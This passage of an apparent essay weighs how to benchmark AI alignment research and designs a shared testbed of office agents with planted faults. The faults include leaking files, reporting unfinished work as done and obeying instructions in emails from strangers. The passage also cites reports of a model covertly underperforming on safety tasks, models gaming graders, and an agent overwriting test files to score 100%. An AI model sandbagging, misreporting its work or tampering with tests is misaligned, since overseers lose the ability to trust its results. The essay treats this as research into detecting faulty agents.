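| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by 2 with the adapter. The harness can also reverse the effect of reasoning. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and only 17.5% at low reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. It may have done better without reasoning on the standard harness because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more into the notes that harness keeps.

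In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game anew each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends tests whose settings match real use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standardised setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

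ARC Prize now publishes both scores because, it says, they measure different things. This is sensible, but people can still quote whichever score they prefer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI announced the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score.

For safety tests, OpenAI has the better argument. A model that loses its reasoning after every action will probably also be worse at carrying out a long attack, so a minimal harness could make a dangerous model look harmless. A test of whether a model is safe to deploy should use the software it will be deployed with, even if this makes models harder to compare.

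The harness also makes it difficult to credit a result to one method. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an ARC entry that combined several cooperating agents, a compressed model, further training and changes to the software that runs it. Frieder concludes that top performance came from many complementary choices rather than any single component. It was just as hard to separate the effects of the parts in the formal-methods entries, and very few people solved the steam boiler in two notations. Alignment researchers, however, can rerun software with one part changed, as in OpenAI's experiment, so they can make many of the controlled comparisons that the formal-methods record lacks.

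### What closing the routes would cost

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the benefits of closing the routes outweigh the drawbacks, which depends on the purpose of the test.

Many alignment tests look for dangers in models rather than compare methods. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will ever blackmail someone should be free to choose the most promising scenario, because one clear case answers the question. Requiring every researcher to use the same ten scenarios would make such a search worse. Sim recommends benchmarks mainly for evaluating technology, where people will use the result and engineering issues dominate. This describes monitors, auditing tools and safety shields quite well, as well as rankings that customers use to choose a model based on how often it misbehaves. The conclusion should apply to these comparisons but not to exploratory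 work.

The formal-methods problems may also have been useful mainly because they created a community and clarified requirements. The railway problem led to corrections in a real specification, which was probably more valuable than learning whether B or Spin did better. If so, an organiser who focuses on fair rankings may lose the main benefit. SV-COMP removed most of the ways a ranking could be unfair, but it gives entrants no credit for noticing that a requirement is wrong.

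FrontierMath suggests that alignment testbeds will need complaints about faulty problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, and removed 7. Before these revisions, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had estimated that all the models then available would together solve less than 70% of the benchmark, even with repeated attempts. A later review, announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Some of the problems that seemed beyond the models may therefore have been faulty. Mathematics has unusually clear right answers, so requirements such as "do not mislead the user" will surely contain more mistakes.

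The most serious difference is that a model, unlike a boiler, may recognise that it is being tested. This doesn't make the older lessons wrong, but a designer who closed all four routes could still get a misleading result. Entrants in 1995 had to look for bugs in their theorem provers, but not for deliberate underperformance. Many alignment testbeds use language models as investigators and judges, and *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports evidence that a model can quietly do worse when the work concerns AI safety. A poor score for an auditing tool could therefore be due to the model that was using it.

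### Is alignment research ready for a benchmark?

Alignment research meets Sim's three prerequisites for benchmarking (maturity, collaboration and a tradition of comparison) to different degrees.

Alignment research is mature enough to have many competing approaches. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found both theoretical and applied work, including attempts to align reward functions with human goals, safer control of robots and proofs of error bounds. A substantial part of the literature reviews other work, as one would expect of a field with a sense of its own identity.

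Alignment researchers also collaborate a good deal. Anthropic and AISI publish tools and models that others can use, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) attempts to set a common agenda. Its references include work on safety cases, removing information from models, and using voting theory to combine people's preferences. Researchers can agree that these topics all matter without agreeing on what would count as success in any of them.

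The tradition of comparison is the weakest of the three. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. It also scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx test, four times the previous best, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the model "pretty misaligned" and especially good at producing what an AI grader will like. Much of the gain on GDPx came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. A model can do both well and still hide a coding failure. The measures disagree at least partly because they measure different things under the same name.

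Sim warns that measuring something often defines it, and advises people to decide what the thing is before they measure it. By this standard, alignment research is ready for an exemplar, with common tasks and open discussion of the results, but not for a single alignment score.

Sim expects this process to take years, which is a problem because AI benchmark scores can rise sharply within months. In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5%. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 6.25% for the day of the announcement, which would be three problems out of 48. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. The errors in the benchmark's first version account for some of the increase, but they affected well under half of the problems. The increase took 14 months, slightly less than the time between the steam boiler seminar and the publication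 of its book. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, with the best OpenAI score on the standard harness going from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September.

Researchers could work on the landing gear problem for seven years because the aircraft stayed the same. If a committee spends three years agreeing on a set of unsafe agents, the agents will be several generations out of date when it finishes. The models and tasks in a testbed age fastest. Consensus still matters because other parts, such as a definition of a false alarm or a rule that every test must include harmless models, could outlast many of them.

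### One common testbed, many tests, or real incidents first

One argument for a common testbed is that results are hard to compare without one. *Does Systems Research Measure Up* surveyed ten recent conferences on computer systems. In more than 80% of cases, researchers had designed their own way to measure a common quantity, such as how fast data crosses a network, and the results were virtually impossible to compare. Pugh adds that disagreement about how to evaluate research on software design had hindered publication and funding and driven researchers to other topics.

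Where common tests exist, good ideas can spread quickly. Sim quotes Raj Reddy's observation that once speech researchers used common databases, successful ideas turned up in other systems within a few months. Sim, Easterbrook and Holt (2003) report a similar success with benchmarks in reverse engineering, the recovery of a program's design from its code. Both examples come from people who favour benchmarks, and in speech recognition everyone agreed on what a correct answer was. Still, two alignment teams that each test a monitor on their own agent have the same problem as the systems researchers, and only a common test can solve it.

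ARC Prize makes the best case for tests that change and stay partly private. It reports the highest scores only on hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that this reduces overfitting and contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. ARC Prize also replaces its benchmarks as models master them, and Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. A fixed public test of unsafe behaviour would have a further weakness, because a model could recognise scenarios it had seen in training.

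Keeping problems private has drawbacks, however. Because the FrontierMath problems are unpublished, few outsiders could have discovered the errors. The benefit is also hard to measure. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had with those it did not. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all the problems but not all the solutions, and the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison covers only one model, and with so few problems it could easily miss a moderate advantage.

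These two positions are partly compatible. ARC Prize keeps the interface and scoring rule the same for everyone but hides and replaces the tasks, and RERS similarly generates new programs for each round. A testbed needs to share only what makes results comparable, which doesn't include the individual tasks. The remaining disagreement is about the harness, because a common setup and a realistic one can produce different rankings.

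OpenAI and AISI have each built a test from a real incident. This approach is attractive because nobody planted the fault or invented the scenario. An incident can also reveal a situation that no designer had considered, such as a hacking exercise that has a working internet connection but no apparent solution. Alignment researchers do not yet know which situations matter, so they have good reason to study incidents before settling on a set of tasks.

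Incidents are rare and happen to particular models, so they can't provide the repeated trials needed to compare methods. Someone has to turn them into tests, which means deciding what counts as an attack, how much the model remembers and what the simulated world returns. OpenAI's and AISI's tests were both based on real incidents, yet they ranked Sol and Astra in opposite orders.

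## A worked design for a shared testbed of unsafe agents

This hypothetical testbed has 40 agents that do office work at a simulated company. They answer email, file documents, arrange meetings and process expense claims. Twenty of the agents have a planted fault, and the rest are clean. Research groups get all 40 in random order and must say which are unsafe and why.

The testbed is for comparing methods of finding faults in agents, not for estimating how often commercial agents misbehave. It isn't meant to showcase methods either, because that aim conflicted with comparison at ABZ. In *Best Practice* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing, what exactly they are measuring and what they are leaving out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance on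 testing language models, also puts objectives first. NAAIMES leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other guidance, including the checklist for agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025).

### The office, its rules and its agents

The company has written rules, and each planted fault breaks one of them. There are five faults:

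- sending confidential files to outside addresses
- approving expense claims above £500 without a manager's signature
- deleting colleagues' files to free up space
- reporting unfinished work as done
- obeying instructions in emails from strangers

Each fault appears only in certain circumstances. For example, the agent that approves large claims might do so only for the sales department.

The organisers train four agents for each fault. They train the first on example conversations, the second on documents that describe the fault, and the third on the answers of another faulty model. For the fourth, they mix the fault into a normal stage of training. With five faults, this gives 20 unsafe agents. The testbed needs this variety because the training recipe strongly affected which tools looked good in AuditBench. Averaged over all tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator succeeded in 51.3%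 of runs on the easiest recipe and 22.2% on the hardest.

The organisers use the same four recipes to teach the clean agents five harmless habits, such as mentioning the weather in every email. Otherwise, a group could get a perfect score just by detecting which agents had received extra training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the benign models also had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase of the final game, the investigators flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbagging models.

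Every agent then has to pass an entry check. In the sandbagging game, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a secret password, and a benign model could lose at most 5 points through its training. In the office, an unsafe agent might have to break its rule in at least 30% of the situations meant to trigger the fault, and a clean one might have to complete 1,000 ordinary tasks without breaking any rule. Both kinds must also be good at office work, because detectors in TrojAI often mistook the ordinary errors of badly trained models for trojans. Such checks can waste a lot of training. Reese and colleagues list 19,264 models in the TrojAI datasets and another 28,235 that were either not accurate enough or surplus.

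The organisers must also check that the simulator matches the written rules, since several mismatches in the highway problem were found only after entrants had started work. They could start with three scripted agents: one that follows every rule and completes every task, one that breaks each rule in turn, and one that does nothing. The last is worth including because Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An idle office agent breaks no rules, so the testbed has to record unfinished work separately. The organisers should also count how often each rule comes up. If the sales department never submits a large claim, the simulator can't expose an agent that would approve one.

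Zhu and colleagues also recommend freezing the environment and keeping the answers where agents can't access them. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything, even though the files were in a password-protected archive. The office therefore has no live websites, and the scoring program runs on a separate machine. The organisers can publish their own answers to the checklist, as *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does for a benchmark of research agents, where it lists the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

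### What each group hands in

Every group must complete a core set of tasks, so that nobody can succeed by solving only the convenient part, as was possible with the steam boiler problem. The group gives a probability that each of the 40 agents is unsafe. For each agent it flags, the group names the rule that the agent breaks and supplies a situation in which this happens. Groups can ask about the rules during the first month, and the organisers publish each answer for everyone.

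The core excludes some useful methods. A safety shield can stop an agent from emailing a confidential file, but it doesn't have to establish whether the agent has a planted fault. A company might well prefer the shield to a diagnosis. A theorem prover can verify the shield but can't tell whether a network with billions of weights is unsafe. Optional parts allow such methods. For instance, a group could run its shield with all 40 agents and report how many rules the agents still broke and how much work they left unfinished. These results belong in a separate table. Groups with little time will probably concentrate on the core, so the optional parts will attract fewer entries.

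Groups also differ in what they can inspect, and the best tool for a customer may not be the best one for a developer. The testbed therefore has three tracks:

| Track | What a group may use | Comparable real situation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages and office tasks | A customer who buys access |
| Weights | Also the agent's weights and activations | An outside auditor |
| Full | Also further training and the model from before the fault was planted | The developer |

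Investigators get the original model only in the third track because comparing an agent with its earlier version can reveal what the training was about. Further training also changes what investigators can find. In the sandbagging game, training a model on a single correct answer restored its full performance and exposed a sandbagger the investigators had missed. But this training sometimes improved benign models too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly.

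A program can judge most of the explanations. It runs the submitted situation ten times and checks whether the agent breaks the named rule. Outside judges, who neither made the agents nor entered a method, settle the remaining disputes. They are most needed when a group finds a real fault in an agent that the organisers had labelled clean. If the judges agree, the organisers change the label for everyone. If a language model helps with the judging, NAAIMES recommends comparing its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.

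Effort figures would be more useful here than in the Light Control study, because the organisers can record the number of messages and the computing time themselves, though they would still rely on the groups to report working hours. The sandbagging game allowed 160 person-hours for five models in its first phase, or 32 hours per model. At that rate, 40 agents would take 1,280 hours, about eight months of full-time work for one person. Few groups could spare that much time, so the full set suits automated methods, and human investigators would need a smaller random selection.

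### What 40 agents can show

Suppose a method flags 16 of the 20 unsafe agents and 4 of the 20 clean ones, giving a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for such small samples. The usual textbook interval is too narrow, and it shrinks to a single point at 100% if a method finds all 20 unsafe agents. The 95% Wilson interval is 58% to 92% for the detection rate and 8% to 42% for the false-alarm rate.

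In the testbed, 16 of the method's 20 alarms are right. The picture changes if only 1% of the agents that companies use are unsafe. Among 10,000 agents, 100 are then unsafe and the method flags 80 of them. It also flags 20% of the 9,900 clean agents, which is 1,980. The share of correct alarms is

80 / (80 + 1,980) ≈ 3.9%.

The method could still be useful for screening, but a flag from it would be a poor reason to shut an agent down. A company would find 80% of the unsafe agents by looking more closely at about a fifth of all its agents.

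The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the alarms to be right. Testing a method on twenty clean agents can't establish a rate this low, because a method that flags none of them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14%. The organisers should therefore publish both rates rather than combine them into one score, especially since SV-COMP's penalties show how much the weighting can matter.

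Suppose a second method finds 13 of the 20 unsafe agents. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.48, which means that two equally good methods would differ by at least this much in nearly half of such comparisons. A Bayesian calculation that starts with no preference between the methods gives an 85% probability that the first is better, which is suggestive but leaves plenty of doubt.

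Both methods examined the same agents, so their results can also be compared agent by agent. In the best case for the first method, it found all 13 agents that the second found and three more. A paired test counts only the agents on which the methods disagree, which here are those three. If the methods were equally good, one of them would find all three and the other none with probability 2 × (½)³ = 25%, so even this result does not show that the first is better. In an unpaired test, the difference from 16 would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the other method found 9 or fewer of the 20. A testbed of forty agents can therefore expose a method that fails badly, but it is too small to rank several reasonable ones.

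### How many agents a comparison needs

The first three rows of the table give the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. Both methods examine the same agents.

| What the organisers want to show | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 80% detection is better than 65%, if the methods' successes are unrelated | About 140 unsafe |
| The same, if only the better method finds 20% of the faults and only the other finds 5% | About 85 unsafe |
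| 80% detection is better than 75%, if the methods' successes are unrelated | About 1,100 unsafe |
| The false-alarm rate is below 0.8% | About 370 clean, with no false alarms |

Ten methods give 45 pairwise comparisons, and some differences will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for testing such differences, reanalyses a public comparison of models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A published table should therefore group methods that the data can't separate, rather than number them from first to last.

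More runs are no substitute for more agents. Sixteen runs on each of 20 agents give a better estimate for those 20, but they are not equivalent to testing 320 agents. Many agents made with the same recipe cause a similar problem, because they tend to be easy or hard to detect together. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested an old formula from survey research for this effect. Applied to the office, n agents with m from each recipe are worth

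n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. The number ρ measures how similar the results are within a recipe, from 0 (no more alike than results from different recipes) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, 140 agents made with four recipes are worth only 32 independent ones. Making more agents with the same four recipes helps very little, because their worth can never exceed 4 / 0.1 = 40. With 28 recipes and ten agents from each, the 280 agents are worth 147, enough for the first comparison in the table.

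The value of 0.1 for ρ is an assumption. In Qiu's data, ρ was about 0.74 for mathematics problems generated from the same template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. To compare two methods, the organisers would calculate ρ from the difference between the methods' results on each agent. Sheshadri and colleagues published results for every tool on every model, which could provide a first estimate, though a rough one because they used only four training recipes. NIST has also published guidance on statistical models that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques and could separate the differences due to agents, recipes and methods.

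The correction is necessary only for conclusions about faults that arise in ways other than the organisers' four recipes. If the organisers only want to know which method works better on those recipes, they need far fewer agents. But that result alone wouldn't justify building the testbed, because a real developer's mistakes won't follow the recipes.

A testbed with 280 unsafe and 370 clean agents would be very large by current standards. TrojAI's largest dataset of large language models had 147 models, though one of its datasets of small text classifiers had 2,664. The organisers could start with 40 agents, treat the results as a trial and add new recipes in each round. If they keep the same rules and core, they can pool results from several rounds for any method that took part in all of them.

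### Secrecy and replication

The organisers divide the agents into three sets, as TrojAI did in most rounds. They give groups a public practice set with the answers, use a secret test set for the official scores, and keep a third set unused until the end. A method that does much better on the practice set than on the test set has probably overfitted.

NIST ran the TrojAI teams' detectors on the secret test models in isolated virtual machines without a network connection. Reese and colleagues rejected sending the models to the teams because the teams could then have inspected them by hand, and the programme's goal was to develop automated detectors.

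In two of the office testbed's three tracks, this arrangement would seriously disadvantage researchers who study activations by hand and follow up whatever looks odd, because they can't do this with secret weights. Those tracks would favour methods that run unattended. The conversation track avoids this problem because people can talk to agents that stay on the organisers' machines. Research software also often needs its authors' help when something goes wrong, so TrojAI provided a separate server with a few public models for debugging.

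Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test or noticing wrong labels. Outside checks might have exposed the errors in FrontierMath sooner. The organisers can reduce the harm by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer key before the round begins. Afterwards, anyone can check that the organisers changed only the labels that the judges decided to change. The organisers should also keep complete logs of the agents and the judges, along with the software versions and settings, as NAAIMES recommends. Groups would get the logs of their own runs immediately and everyone else's when the round ends. Until then, they have to trust the organisers to report the results correctly.

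### Storing, sharing and retiring the agents

A full copy of a model the size of those in AuditBench takes up about 140 gigabytes, so 40 copies would need about 5.6 terabytes. Sheshadri and colleagues trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that modify an otherwise unchanged model. The organisers can do the same and store only one copy of the original model and 40 adapters.

AuditBench and the sandbagging game both released their models openly. Open release is reasonable for an agent that approves invented expense claims, as long as its name and documentation make clear that it is unsafe. An agent trained to leak files is riskier, because someone could install it in a real office by mistake or on purpose. The organisers could give such agents only to registered institutions with a named contact, a condition TrojAI set for its entrants. Agents that can attack other computers should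 stay on isolated machines even after the round. The incidents of 2026 showed that telling an agent it has no internet access isn't enough.

A public institute is the natural choice to run the secret tests, because it can pay for secure machines and has no method of its own to promote. NIST (2026) has launched a programme that uses common measures to test volunteers' AI models on unseen data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with models that process both images and text, so it would have to be extended to cover office agents.

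The public part of the testbed needs no new software because it can use *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open framework, which has components for tool use, long conversations and grading by models. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect had secure environments for running agents. The institute reports more than 240 contributors to the main package.

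Somebody still has to keep the individual tests working. In Manifund's *inspect evals*, a page on a funding site, the maintainers of a shared collection of tests for Inspect describe bringing contributed tests up to standard and adjusting them after user feedback. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection, according to its *inspect-evals*. It accepts code changes only from approved contributors but invites anyone who finds a fault to upload logs showing it. The office testbed could adopt the same rule. People who make the agents for one round should not enter a method in that round, but they could enter the next one while another group makes the agents.

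The organisers announce a retirement date at the start, perhaps twelve months after opening, because the underlying model will soon be out of date. They retire the round earlier if the best methods all score too highly to be told apart. When the round ends, they publish the answer key, the remaining logs and every agent that is safe to release. The next round gets a new version number and new agents built on a newer model. To compare old and new methods, the organisers need the old software to keep working after its authors have moved on. TrojAI therefore required official entries to be able to retrain themselves on a new set of models, and the office testbed should do the same.
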